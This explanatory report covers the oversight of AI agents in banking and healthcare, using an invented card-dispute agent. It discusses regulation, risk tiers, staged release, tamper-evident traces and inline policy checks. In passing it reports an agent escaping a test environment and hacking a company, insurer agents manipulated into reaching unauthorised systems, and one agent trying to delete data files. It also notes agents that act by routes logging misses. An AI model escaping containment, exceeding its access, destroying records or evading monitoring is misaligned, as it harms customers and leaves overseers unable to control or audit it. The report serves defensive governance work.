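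The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. An agent that books appointments or sends bills is not a device. Software that suggests a treatment can also be exempt if a clinician can review the basis for the suggestion and does not have to rely on it. An agent that changed an insulin dose by itself would act without a clinician's review, so its maker would normally need the FDA's authorisation before selling it.

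Once a device is in use, the FDA's general rules require its maker to investigate complaints and report serious injuries. They do not require anyone to monitor the software in real time, though the FDA can set extra conditions for particular types of device. The agency can also approve a plan that lets the maker of an AI device update its model within agreed limits without a new application. This matters for agents because earlier test results may no longer apply once the model changes. The plan does not cover unintended changes, which the hospital may be the first to notice.

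### Guidance for banks, brokers and insurers

The American *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes agents, but this has limited effect on real-time monitoring because the guidance lets each bank decide how often to monitor even the models it covers. It also excludes simple rule-based software, such as the program that enforces the dispute agent's $500 limit. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

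Banks must still meet general federal standards for safety and soundness, which require internal controls that suit the bank's size and the risk of its activities. Regulators can demand a plan from a bank that falls short. Even without a rule about AI, examiners would have grounds to object if a bank let an agent make payments with no limit and no way to stop it. But they have no text that specifies in advance how much monitoring is enough.

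The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, moved part of the way towards one on 4 November 2026. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, together with their promise and potential, and does not mean that banks have machines more intelligent than people.

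The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is the right approach, and it matches the contrast between the dispute agent and an agent that proposes fraud rules. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers.

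Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework covers real-time monitoring in its part on performance. Under the framework, monitoring and "in-line real time observability" may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Observability means being able to tell what a system is doing from the data it produces. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it and suspend the system.

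The framework permits and gently encourages real-time monitoring but does not require it. These passages use the word "may", and according to the law firm, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and creates no enforceable requirements. Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, the document shows which subjects an examiner might raise, and a bank that runs a payment agent would be wise to be ready to explain how it monitors the agent. The OCC plans to update the text regularly.

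FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns brokers that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, how to track its actions, where to involve a person and how to restrict what the agent does. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervising a broker's business apply whatever technology the broker uses.

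The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, began consulting in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents. The draft covered human oversight, testing and monitoring, in proportion to the risk of each use. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but how well a firm follows the guidelines can affect how risky MAS considers it.

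British regulators rely mainly on existing duties to customers and on rules that make named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and its schemes for testing AI with firms. In the United States, state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin through their national association in December 2023, and many states have since issued it. The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written programme governing their use of AI, including checks for drift in model performance. It predates most use of agents and sets no timetable for monitoring.

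### International advice

The Financial Stability Board has no power over banks and describes its 12 practices as a menu. They remain voluntary in the final report of 15 October 2026. However, many of the national authorities that do have power over banks are members of the Board, and they may include its advice in their own guidance. Four of the practices concern the governance of the whole organisation and eight concern the management of AI from selection to daily use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

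The Financial Stability Board's June draft described steps such as giving each agent its own identifier, listing the actions an agent may not take or may take only with approval, and keeping agents away from payment systems unless a person carries out the transaction. Firms could also monitor which tools an agent uses, since an agent that opens more customer records than its task needs may have drifted beyond its purpose. The draft said only that monitoring may in some cases need to be continuous or done by AI, and firms were to choose the frequency for each use. It also described several forms of human oversight, including a kill switch.

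The board made its advice on agents stricter between June and October, after receiving comments on the draft. It also cited financial firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring. Meanwhile, a series of incidents worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, The Express Tribune reports. The final version calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. In one of its case studies, DIGIT reports, a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

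The board dropped the label "synthetic employees" and added the request for risk-based approval triggers. The dispute agent's $500 limit is a trigger based only on the amount. A risk-based trigger might also stop the agent before it writes to an address the customer changed yesterday, or before it gives the same customer a fourth refund in a month. These conditions are invented, but they show how a firm could ask for approval in a few dangerous cases without sending every $80 refund to a member of staff. The issuer would have to check the conditions before each action, so the advice leads towards real-time control without prescribing it.

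### What binds the dispute agent

An issuer that compared these texts with its own agent would find that the strictest ones do not apply to it.

| Text | Force | Real-time monitoring | Does it cover the dispute agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Binding | Required, with alerts within five seconds | No, the agent does not trade |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding | Requires checks before each order and immediate trade reports | No, for the same reason |
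| DORA | Binding | Requires prompt detection of unusual activity | Yes, if the issuer is in the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires monitoring and a means to stop, at no set speed | Probably not |
| Regulation Z | Binding | Silent | Yes, if the issuer is in the US |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Requires logs and regular review, permits more | No, the agent holds no patient data |
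| US model risk guidance | Guidance | Leaves the frequency to the bank | No, though it probably covers the fraud score |
| OCC framework | Guidance for examiners | Mentioned as an option | Yes, if the issuer is a national bank |
| Financial Stability Board report | Advice | Leaves the frequency to the firm | Yes |

An American issuer could therefore review the agent once a day without breaking any rule that mentions monitoring, but it would still be responsible for every wrongful refusal and misdirected letter.

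### Whether rules should be more prescriptive

Whether the law should demand more is debatable. The Financial Stability Board said in its June draft that it did not intend to impose a prescriptive approach. In its response, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, welcomed the board's work and its efforts towards a consistent approach across countries (GFMA, 2026). The association also said that generative and agentic AI could bring significant benefits.

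One good reason to be wary of prescriptive rules is that they take years to arrive. The EU adopted its trading regulation in 2016 and applied it from 2018. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its high-risk duties will start in December 2027 at the earliest. Agents have changed a great deal in less time. A uniform rule could also waste money. If every agent needed an alert within five seconds, a bank would have to build one for software that drafts internal memos, leaving less to spend on watching the agent that pays refunds.

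However, flexible guidance can leave risks that no one in the firm is responsible for. Certavixx Technologies, which also responded to the draft, argues that agents may not fit any of a bank's established risk categories now that the American model guidance leaves them out. For instance, the security team manages the dispute agent's credentials, the payments team manages the refund system, and the data team manages the customer records. Each team can do its job well while no one is responsible for the agent's overall authority to pay refunds. The company proposes that firms check and approve the complete system of decisions and actions, where today they might approve only the model.

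Vagueness is also a problem for firms that want to comply. Andrew Devin, who responded as an individual, asked whether the final practices should specify what evidence a firm needs before it can treat an important AI-assisted decision as defensible. A bank that has to guess may keep too little evidence or spend heavily to store everything. Voluntary practice also varies. Only about half of the firms in the British regulators' survey reported any ongoing monitoring of AI, although some of the others may have had nothing that needed it.

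Trading offers the best evidence on whether strict rules work, but that evidence is inconclusive. Rule 15c3-5 did not prevent Knight's losses. Trading is also unusually easy to regulate this way, because a program can compare an order's price, size and time with set limits, and disorderly trading shows up in the same numbers within seconds. A wrong refund has the same format and often the same amount as a right one, and a person may need half an hour with the file to tell which it is. No firm could reliably comply with a law that required an alert within five seconds of every wrong refund, and firms would probably respond by buying monitors that satisfied only its wording.

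The case for prescriptive rules is much stronger where a program can check compliance by counting. A legislator can require any agent able to move customers' money to have an hourly payout limit, a named person responsible for it and a tested way to stop it, all without knowing how a language model works. Such a rule would still apply if the model changed, and it would place no burden on an agent that only writes drafts.

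## Deciding what each agent may do and how closely it is watched

Until a legislator imposes such limits, each firm has to set its own. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), Stanley argues that the lack of definitive guidance on agents does not excuse banks from facing the risks. Before an agent starts work, the firm needs to know that it exists, name an owner and write down what it may do. The firm can then assign the agent a risk tier, which determines how strictly the firm controls it, and choose how closely people will watch it.

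### Listing the agents

Customers Bank, an American regional bank, told analysts that it had more than 500 agents in production, according to the blog Zirahn. If each assessment took half a working day, one person would need about a year to assess them all. A firm with that many agents could first sort them with a few questions, such as whether the agent can move money, change a record, read customers' data or send anything outside the firm. If the answer to all of these is no, the firm may only need to record the agent's name and owner.

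Customers Bank also expects supervisors to ask for simpler frameworks from smaller banks. That is probably right about the paperwork, since the OCC tells its examiners to take a bank's size into account. But wrongly losing a $900 claim harms a customer as much at a small bank as at a large one.

A firm that only asks each department to report its agents will miss some. An employee can build a simple agent in an afternoon with ordinary office software, and a supplier can add one to a product the firm already uses. It therefore helps to check credentials and bills too, since an agent needs credentials to reach the firm's systems, and most agents send text to a model provider that charges for it. A credential or bill that matches no reported agent is worth investigating. An agent that runs under an employee's own login will escape the credential check, but it may still show up in the bills.

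### Naming an owner

The owner should be one person with the authority to restrict the agent or switch it off. For the dispute agent, the natural choice is the head of card disputes rather than the engineer who built it, because she already answers for whether customers get the right decision. The agent runs 20 hours a day, so she also needs deputies who can halt it while she is asleep. Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, advises banks to document who can shut down each AI tool, what the tool may do and what customer data it can reach. Boyd considers this most important for agents that change account records or execute transactions, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026).

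Risk teams can easily disagree about who is responsible for an agent and how risky it is. The OCC expects the effects of AI to show up in existing categories such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This saves banks from creating a new bureaucracy, but it also means that several teams can assess the same agent. The model risk team may point out that its guidance now excludes agents. The security team may rate the dispute agent as low risk because it cannot browse the internet, while the compliance team rates it as high risk because a wrong refusal can break the law.

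Applying the strictest rating until a senior executive decides otherwise would settle most of these disputes. Leaving them open is risky because someone has to be able to answer for the whole agent. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and who independently challenges that work.

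### Writing down what the agent may do

Under the OCC's framework, a bank may record what an agent is and is not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster adds that the bank may do this before the agent goes live and again after any material change. For the dispute agent, the record might look like this:

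| Entry | The dispute agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card disputes, with two deputies |
| Purpose | Investigate and decide customers' disputes over card charges |
| Not for | Credit decisions or complaints about staff |
| Started by | The case system, when a customer files a dispute |
| Data | The account, transaction and earlier disputes of the customer in the open case |
| May do alone | Read the case, refund up to $500, decline a claim, record its reasons, send the decision, close the case |
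| May do with approval | Refund more than $500 |
| May not do | Change an address, raise a credit limit, close an account |
| Suspend if | It makes more than 60 refunds in an hour, or a letter reaches the wrong customer |

The entry on data should cover only the account the agent is working on, because the agent never needs more than one at a time. Writing "customer accounts" is an easy mistake, and it would let the agent open any of the issuer's accounts. Security engineers call the narrower approach least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

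A list of forbidden actions can never be complete, because nobody can foresee everything a language model might attempt. The issuer should therefore treat any action not on the permitted lists as forbidden. The explicit prohibitions are mostly for the staff. A colleague who would like the agent to update addresses, for example, can see that somebody has already considered and rejected the idea. The issuer's software has to enforce the record, which cannot block an action by itself.

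### The OCC's risk tiers

The OCC suggests that a bank classify an agent by the possible consequences of a failure, how much of the decision the bank has delegated to it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors a bank could consider. The table applies them to the dispute agent and to a second invented agent, which uses a more advanced model to draft internal memos.

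| Factor | Dispute agent | Memo-drafting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | A customer gets or loses a refund | A colleague reads a draft |
| Reversibility | Good for refunds, poor for letters | Good, until somebody relies on the draft |
| Customer and financial impact | $80,000 of refunds a day | None directly |
| Autonomy | Acts alone up to $500 | A person decides whether to use the text |
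| Data sensitivity | Names, addresses and purchases | Depends on the memo |
| Explainability | Poor | Poor |
| Provenance (where the model and data come from) | An outside vendor's model, merchants' documents | An outside vendor's model, internal documents |
| Permission scope | A dozen tools, including payments | Reads files, writes drafts |
| Interdependencies | Relies on the fraud score and the refund system | Few |

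The dispute agent belongs in a higher tier than the memo agent because its mistakes reach customers before anyone reviews them. This is true even though the two agents are about equally hard to explain and the memo agent has the more capable model. A simple program that paid every claim below $50 would also belong in a higher tier, since an error in its one rule would send out wrong payments all day.

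Sophistication still affects risk when two agents have the same permissions. A rule-based program uses a permission only in the ways its programmers wrote down, whereas a language model might use it in any way the permission allows, so a firm would be right to put the language model in the higher tier. The OCC's approach leaves room for this by considering explainability and autonomy. It only prevents a firm from starting with the technology and watching its most sophisticated drafting tool more closely than its payment agent.

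An agent's autonomy alone would be a poor guide to what it should be allowed to do and how closely it should be watched. In *9 seconds*, mhsu2112 wants banks to base their supplier-risk framework on an agent's autonomy instead of on labels attached to the vendor. That would be better than using the labels, but the agent that drafts fraud rules in the Financial Stability Board's case study would score high on autonomy even though it cannot apply any of the rules itself.

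State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and its own risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank would benefit from keeping its answers on each factor as well as the final tier, so that it can convert them if an examiner uses another scale.

Tiers also tempt people to understate risk. A high tier means more testing, more meetings and a later launch, and the person who fills in the form often wants to launch. Averaging the scores makes it easy to hide a serious risk. If a firm averages nine factors scored from 1 to 5, an agent that scores 5 because it could cause a disaster, and 1 on everything else, averages only 1.4. A better method lets the worst consequence set a minimum tier that no other answer can lower. Somebody outside the owner's department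 should confirm the score, and should be suspicious if dozens of agents land just below the line where the extra work begins or if one agent has been split into two that each qualify for a lower tier.

### Tiers for agents and tiers for actions

So far the dispute agent has had one tier for everything it does, but its actions vary widely in risk. Suppose the disputes team asks for a new tool to let the agent close accounts it suspects of repeated false claims. An issuer that assigned a tier to each action might choose tiers like these.

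| Action (invented example) | Worst likely result | Can the issuer undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case | The agent sees data it did not need | Nothing to reverse | Log it |
| Send a letter | A stranger learns a customer's details | No | Check the recipient automatically before sending |
| Refund $80 | The issuer loses $80 | Usually | Let the agent act, with an hourly cap |
| Refund $900 | The issuer loses $900 | Usually | A person approves first |
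| Close an account | A customer cannot pay for food or rent | Only in part | A person approves first, or no tool at all |

If the issuer assigned a single tier to the whole agent, it would have to choose which of these actions to plan for. If it planned for account closures, staff would have to approve all 24,000 calls a day, two thirds of which are lookups that change nothing. At 30 seconds each, this would take 200 hours, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. If the issuer instead planned for the typical $80 refund and had staff check a sample of cases the next day, the agent could close an account or write to the wrong person before anyone checked.

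Action tiers require far less staff time. If the agent proposed 20 refunds above $500 and five account closures a day, and a person took ten minutes to consider each one, the approvals would take about four hours a day. The OCC's framework permits this kind of mixture. It distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, in which a person approves an action before it happens, from human-on-the-loop control, in which a person watches and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may choose between them by weighing factors such as consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of work.

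But action tiers can miss dangers that arise only from a combination of actions. The agent could pay a $900 claim as two refunds of $450, neither of which needs approval, or make a thousand refunds that each look trivial. A harmless lookup and a standard letter can together disclose a customer's address. A scale based on dollars can also miss the risk in refusals. A declined claim moves no money, so it would rank at the bottom, although a wrongful refusal may be the issuer's most serious legal exposure.

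The issuer therefore needs tiers for both agents and actions. The agent's tier can determine how much testing it gets, who approves its release, how often the owner reviews it and how much it may pay out in total. This tier should reflect the most dangerous combination of the agent's tools. Action tiers determine what happens each time the agent calls a tool. Somebody has to revise them whenever a tool changes, and that effort would be wasted on the memo agent, which does only one kind of thing.

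### Releasing an agent in stages

A firm makes these decisions before it has seen the agent do real work, so a cautious firm starts with tight supervision and loosens it as evidence accumulates. For example, one institution in the Financial Stability Board's draft kept its agent away from financial transactions at first.

A release plan can have more precise stages. In an invented plan for the dispute agent, a person approves every refund or refusal in the first 100 cases. For the next 400 cases, a person reviews the decisions after the agent carries them out. After that, a person checks a sample each week.

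The first stage can prevent wrong decisions, but the second can only discover them, so the move between them at case 101 is the most important step in the plan. A system that gets 3% of its cases wrong has just under a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of handling 100 in a row correctly. After 100 cases without an error, a firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3%. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of error-free cases, so 500 such cases would put the rate below about 0.6%.

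For an agent that handles 2,000 cases a day, 3% is a weak guarantee, because it would still allow 60 wrong cases a day. To get the figure below 0.1%, the issuer would need about 3,000 clean cases. The agent could produce those in a day and a half, but checking them would take a person 150 hours at three minutes each.

Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If the agent did something terrible in one case in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no sign of it in the first 100 cases, but with 2,000 cases a day the issuer could expect it about twice daily. Rare types of action are hard to check for the same reason. If 20 of the 2,000 daily cases were refunds above $500, the first 100 cases would include only one on average, which is almost no evidence about large refunds. The issuer should therefore count clean cases separately for each type of action. Collecting 100 large refunds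 would take five days.

The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they catch only half, the 3% limit becomes about 6%. And it assumes that later cases resemble the early ones, which is doubtful. The issuer may start the agent on simple disputes, and a dishonest merchant has little reason to attack it until it decides claims on its own.

A more subtle mistake is to restart the count after every error. An agent with a 3% error rate will probably fail its first attempt at 100 clean cases, but if the issuer lets it keep trying, it will complete 100 in a row after about 670 cases on average. For the dispute agent, that is less than seven hours' work. The issuer should decide in advance how many cases to test and how many errors to accept. With one error in 100 cases, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.7% at the same level of confidence.

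The Utah pilot sensibly addresses part of this problem by keeping the list of treatments short while supervision loosens. The worst result of a wrong acne cream is usually mild, so it is acceptable for a physician to learn about some errors afterwards. The same schedule would be hard to defend for a system that prescribed blood thinners. A card issuer could apply the same principle by letting the agent refund up to $50 alone at first, and raising the limit only after the agent has handled enough cases without errors at the current one.

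### When to decide again

An approval covers only the agent as the firm assessed it, so the firm should review its decision when the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit, access to more data, a different model or a new group of users. It should also do so after an incident or a large increase in the number of cases. A short review is enough for some changes, such as raising the dispute agent's limit from $500 to $550. If the issuer changed the model, it would have to repeat its tests, because a new model could change how the agent uses every tool it has.

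An agent's permissions tend to grow through small requests that each make sense. Suppose that in January the disputes team asks for the agent to see old addresses, because letters keep coming back. In March it asks for a tool to correct addresses, to save staff typing. In May it asks for the agent to order replacement cards when a dispute involves a stolen one. Together, these permissions could let a fraudster who slips an instruction into the agent's input have a customer's new card sent to a different house. A review of the May request alone would probably miss this, so the reviewer has to consider all the agent's tools, including those that others approved months ago.

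Unused permissions accumulate too, as they did in the identity-checking deployment. An expiry date on every permission would help, because the owner would have to request it again, and the firm could compare what the agent is allowed to do with what it has done. If the dispute agent has not looked at an old address in three months, it probably doesn't need access to old addresses.

The OCC's framework suggests that someone with authority approve an agent at important stages of its lifecycle. It would be reasonable to apply this more strictly to changes that give the agent more power than to changes that restrict it. The head of card disputes should be able to lower the refund limit or remove a tool at once, on her own judgement, but any request to expand the agent's powers should also need approval from a second person who gains nothing from the launch.

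## Recording what an agent does

A firm needs a record of an agent's actions, called a trace, to compare what the agent did with what it is allowed to do. The firm has to capture the trace while the agent is running, because a language model does not remember a case after the task ends. If asked a month later why it had paid a refund, the model could only give a plausible guess.

### The contents of a trace

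This is a possible trace for the $80 charge that the cardholder did not recognise. All the details are invented.

| Time | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Case 48213 starts. Agent: disputes-03. Acting for: the card issuer. Started by: the case system | Model version 4.1, prompt version 27 |
| 10:02:03 | Open the case file | Customer does not recognise an $80 charge |
| 10:02:06 to 10:02:15 | Read the account, the transaction, the merchant's details and earlier disputes | References to four records |
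| 10:02:18 | Read the merchant's delivery evidence | None on file |
| 10:02:21 | Get the fraud score | 0.62 |
| 10:02:24 | Read the disputes policy | Version 12, in force |
| 10:02:27 | Refund $80 | Paid, within the $500 limit |
| 10:02:30 | Write the reasons | "No proof of delivery" |
| 10:02:33 | Send the decision | Sent to the address on file |
| 10:02:36 | Close the case | Refunded |
| Nine days later | Merchant sends proof of delivery | An employee reverses the refund |

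The refund turned out to be wrong, but the trace shows that the agent had no delivery evidence when it paid. The issuer may therefore only need to give merchants longer to reply. If the evidence had been on file, the issuer would need to fix the agent. Most logging stops when a case closes, so the issuer has to link later events to the trace.

The version numbers help explain sudden changes. If refunds jump on a Tuesday, the issuer can check whether somebody changed the model, the prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or the policy on Monday. For a $900 refund, the trace would also need to record who approved it, when, and what was on her screen, because her approval means little if the screen left out the delivery evidence.

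A trace should include failed attempts too. If the agent tries to change an address and the system refuses, no harm results, but the owner would want to know. In the design that Guda and colleagues published after their identity-checking deployment, the system writes one entry before each tool call and another after it. If the program crashes while issuing a refund, the unmatched first entry shows that the refund may have gone out. Without that entry, the agent might restart and pay the customer twice.

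The first row of the trace identifies the agent and the firm it acts for. An agent's name in a text field proves little, because any program could write it there. The issuer can rely on the name if each agent has its own credential and the system that receives the call records which credential it used. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching an identity record to every task when it starts. The record holds the organisation, the user, the user's role, the permitted tools and data, and an expiry time. Every component refuses a request without the record, and components further along can receive narrower permissions but never broader ones. The design suits firms in which one employee's request can commit the whole organisation, though the researchers have not tested it in production.

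### Reconstructing a decision from one case number

Guda and colleagues argue that security research covers how somebody could attack their agents, but not what the firm would have to prove after the agents had acted. In consumer finance, they say, the firm most needs to be able to reconstruct, from a single case identifier, which factors decided the outcome and whether every policy the agent applied was the current, approved version.

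At first, the team's own system logged tool calls well enough for engineers to find bugs, but the entries had no case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not find the lookups behind the rejection. The team then required a case number in every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Afterwards, internal audit could retrieve the full chain of calls for any case. A firm that is still building its tools can add the number with far less work.

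From this experience they derive five control invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every case.

| Invariant | Requirement | For the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case-bound continuity | Every consequential step carries the same case identifier | All 12 calls carry the number 48213 |
| Least-privilege tool access | The agent uses only tools allowed for its role and workflow | It has no tool for changing addresses |
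| Current-policy grounding | Every decision that depends on a policy uses the approved version in force | It applies version 12 of the disputes policy |
| Inference-boundary redaction | The model receives only selected fields, with personal data removed | It receives a code in place of the customer's name |
| Decision-evidence reconstruction | The case identifier alone leads to the tools, policy, redactions and factors behind the decision | An auditor can rebuild the table above |

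In their design, a program checks the log before the decision becomes final and sends the case to a person if anything is missing. They prove that a case passes exactly when all five conditions hold. The proof follows fairly directly from the definitions but depends on strong assumptions. Every tool call and every call to the model must go through the controls, and the log must be unaltered and contain every field that the program tests. The lists of permissions and approved policies must also be correct. Even then, a passing case may contain a wrong decision, because the program only tests whether somebody could reconstruct the decision.

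Their outdated-policy failure shows how much depends on those lists. The old policy still counted as approved because the new one was waiting for a reviewer's signature, so a trace would have looked in order. The paper suggests sending cases to a person whenever a replacement policy is awaiting approval. It describes the signature step as both the cause of the failure and the later remedy, so the exact sequence is unclear.

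The evidence for the five invariants comes from one deployment at an unnamed institution, whose audit records are confidential. The published code runs on synthetic data and is separate from the production system. The earlier process was also a weak baseline, because human reviewers had worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the firm could not reconstruct some of their cases. The argument is convincing for decisions that a customer can challenge one at a time, but less complete for faults that affect many customers. If the issuer discovers a mistake in version 12 of its policy, it has to find every case that used that version, so it must be able to search its traces by version, tool and date as well as by case number.

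### Where to record

A firm can record an agent's actions in the program around the model, at a gateway through which tool calls pass, or in the operating system of the computer that runs the agent.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The model's input and output, tool names, arguments and case number | Actions that do not start as tool calls, and anything a faulty program fails to log |
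| Gateway | The full content of each request that passes through it | The model's reasoning, and any action that takes another route |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | The tool's name, the case and the content of messages |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect and identifies which of them a control in each position could check. A basic gateway can reliably check only one route, and a gateway that handles all the agent's tool servers checks three. Controls in the agent's program check five. A control in the operating system could in principle check 13, but it would show only that a program had opened a file, not which customer's case the file belonged to. It would also pick up activity from unrelated programs on the same computer.

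They then replayed 15 fixed actions, seven of them tool calls, and compared each control's records with those of an independent sensor in the operating system. A gateway combined with controls in the agent's program covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and connecting directly to the network. ActPlane, an operating-system control, missed all seven tool calls but covered seven of the other eight actions. Using both would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

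The test covered only four of the 15 routes and used no language model, so it does not show how often real agents leave the expected route. If the dispute agent has only its dozen tools and cannot run code or open its own connections, a gateway log plus the program's own log would probably be enough. An agent that writes and runs programs also needs recording in the operating system.

The issuer can also check its traces, with little effort, against the records of the systems that carry out the agent's requests. For example, it can compare the traces every night with the refund system's own ledger. If a refund in the ledger matches no trace, the agent, or someone using its credential, acted by a route that the issuer was not recording.

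### Protecting and keeping the log

An agent should be able to add entries to its log but not change or delete them. The log should be stored where the agent cannot edit it, because an agent may try to delete data files, as the insurer's agent did during testing. People may also want to alter a log, especially after an expensive mistake.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a common way to detect tampering with a log. For each entry, the system calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain at that point. But an administrator who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so the system lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that they cannot overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) raises the same concern about trust and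 proposes anchoring the evidence in a blockchain, but accepts that trusted timestamps or other append-only records could also work. A card issuer could get most of the benefit by sending one hash a day to its external auditor. This would expose changes made to entries after that day's hash was sent, but not changes made to the day's entries before then.

No single retention period covers every agent. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk uses, while Regulation Z requires American card issuers to keep evidence of compliance for two years. The issuer also has to keep old policies and prompts for as long as it keeps the traces that refer to them, since a reference to "version 12" is useless without the text of that version. The issuer may be unable to keep the model itself if a vendor withdraws it.

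An auditor or examiner is likely to pick some closed cases, especially refusals, and ask for the evidence, policy and approvals behind each. In the identity-checking deployment, auditors also looked at permissions the agents had never misused. Guda and colleagues conclude that a firm must be able to show an agent *could not* have exceeded its mandate, which a log of good behaviour cannot prove. The issuer therefore needs to keep a history of the agent's permissions alongside its traces.

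### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the dispute agent also writes its reasons into the file. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested documenting an agent's reasoning each time it decides something on its own, along with the tools it used and how it interpreted success. The final guidance, as The Express Tribune reported, warns that agents may interpret their goals "in unexpected ways", and written reasoning can reveal this early. If the dispute agent wrote that it had declined a claim to close the case quickly, its owner would know what to investigate.

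However, the draft described this documentation as falling "short of full explainability". In the trace above, the model generated "no proof of delivery" three seconds after the refund. That explanation fits the facts, but the high fraud score might have been the deciding factor, and the model could still have generated the same explanation. Reasoning written before the action has a similar weakness, because the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that its stated reasons determined its choice. A vendor may also return only a summary of the reasoning.

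Experiments give better evidence of what caused a decision. The issuer could rerun the case 20 times with the fraud score and 20 times without it, using test tools that move no money. If the agent paid the refund 19 times with the score and only four times without it, the score clearly mattered, whatever the written reasons were. This works only if the issuer has kept the inputs and can still run the same model, and it is too slow to use on every case. For routine refusals, the issuer can at least check that each reason in the letter matches a fact in the trace and a rule in the policy. This check would catch invented reasons but miss true ones that played no part in the decision.

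### The costs of recording

Storage is the smallest cost. Suppose each of the 12 calls adds 5 kilobytes of text to the model's input. If the issuer saves the entire input at every call, a case needs 390 kilobytes and two years of cases need about 570 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Saving only the new text at each call would cut this to under 90 gigabytes. Photographs and scanned documents would add more.

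Privacy is a more serious problem. Over two years, the traces would collect details of almost 1.5 million disputes, including purchases that may reveal a customer's illness or religion. Engineers who have no reason to open a customer's account might be able to read the same data in the log. Fatouros and colleagues would store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever feasible. This helps, but each reference has to point to the record as it was at the time. Otherwise, a reference to "the customer's address" would be misleading if she had moved since the letter went out.

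Redaction also created manual work in the identity-checking deployment, where people had to handle the unusual cases that needed more information than the selected fields contained.

The log also records what staff do. If it records how long each person takes to approve a refund, the issuer can spot people who approve everything without looking, but a manager could use the same figures to rank employees by speed. The issuer should decide who may use this data, and for what, before it starts collecting it.

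European data protection law requires firms to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A firm will find it hard to justify recording everything in case it proves useful. The right to have data erased does not apply where the law obliges the firm to keep it, but that exception does not cover anything else the firm chose to log. As a partial solution, the system in *aiAuthZ* wipes the encrypted contents of an entry when the retention period ends but keeps its hash and the decision, so the chain remains intact. The issuer could still prove that it had refused a claim, but it could no longer explain why. It should therefore keep the contents for as long as the customer or a supervisor can challenge the decision.

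The issuer can reduce the conflict by recording less about low-stakes actions. It should keep a full record of a refusal or a letter, but the time, the case number and a reference are usually enough for a routine lookup. It can't cut too far, though, because a lookup that seemed routine may later be needed to explain why the agent declined a claim, for example if it returned another customer's delivery evidence.

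## Checking actions before they take effect

An inline check is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The issuer needs one to prevent harm that even a complete trace cannot undo, such as a letter sent to the wrong address.

### How an inline check works

Suppose the dispute agent's model proposes the $80 refund in case 48213. The program around the model sends this tool call to a separate component, often called a policy engine, instead of to the refund system. The policy engine looks up the facts it needs, such as how much the issuer has already refunded in this case, and checks the request against the issuer's rules. It then returns one of four answers.

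| Answer | What happens next | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The refund system carries out the request | An $80 refund within every limit |
| Change | The engine alters the request and checks it again | It removes the full card number from a letter |
| Hold | The request waits for a person | A $900 refund |
| Refuse | The request goes no further, and the model receives a reason | A change of address |

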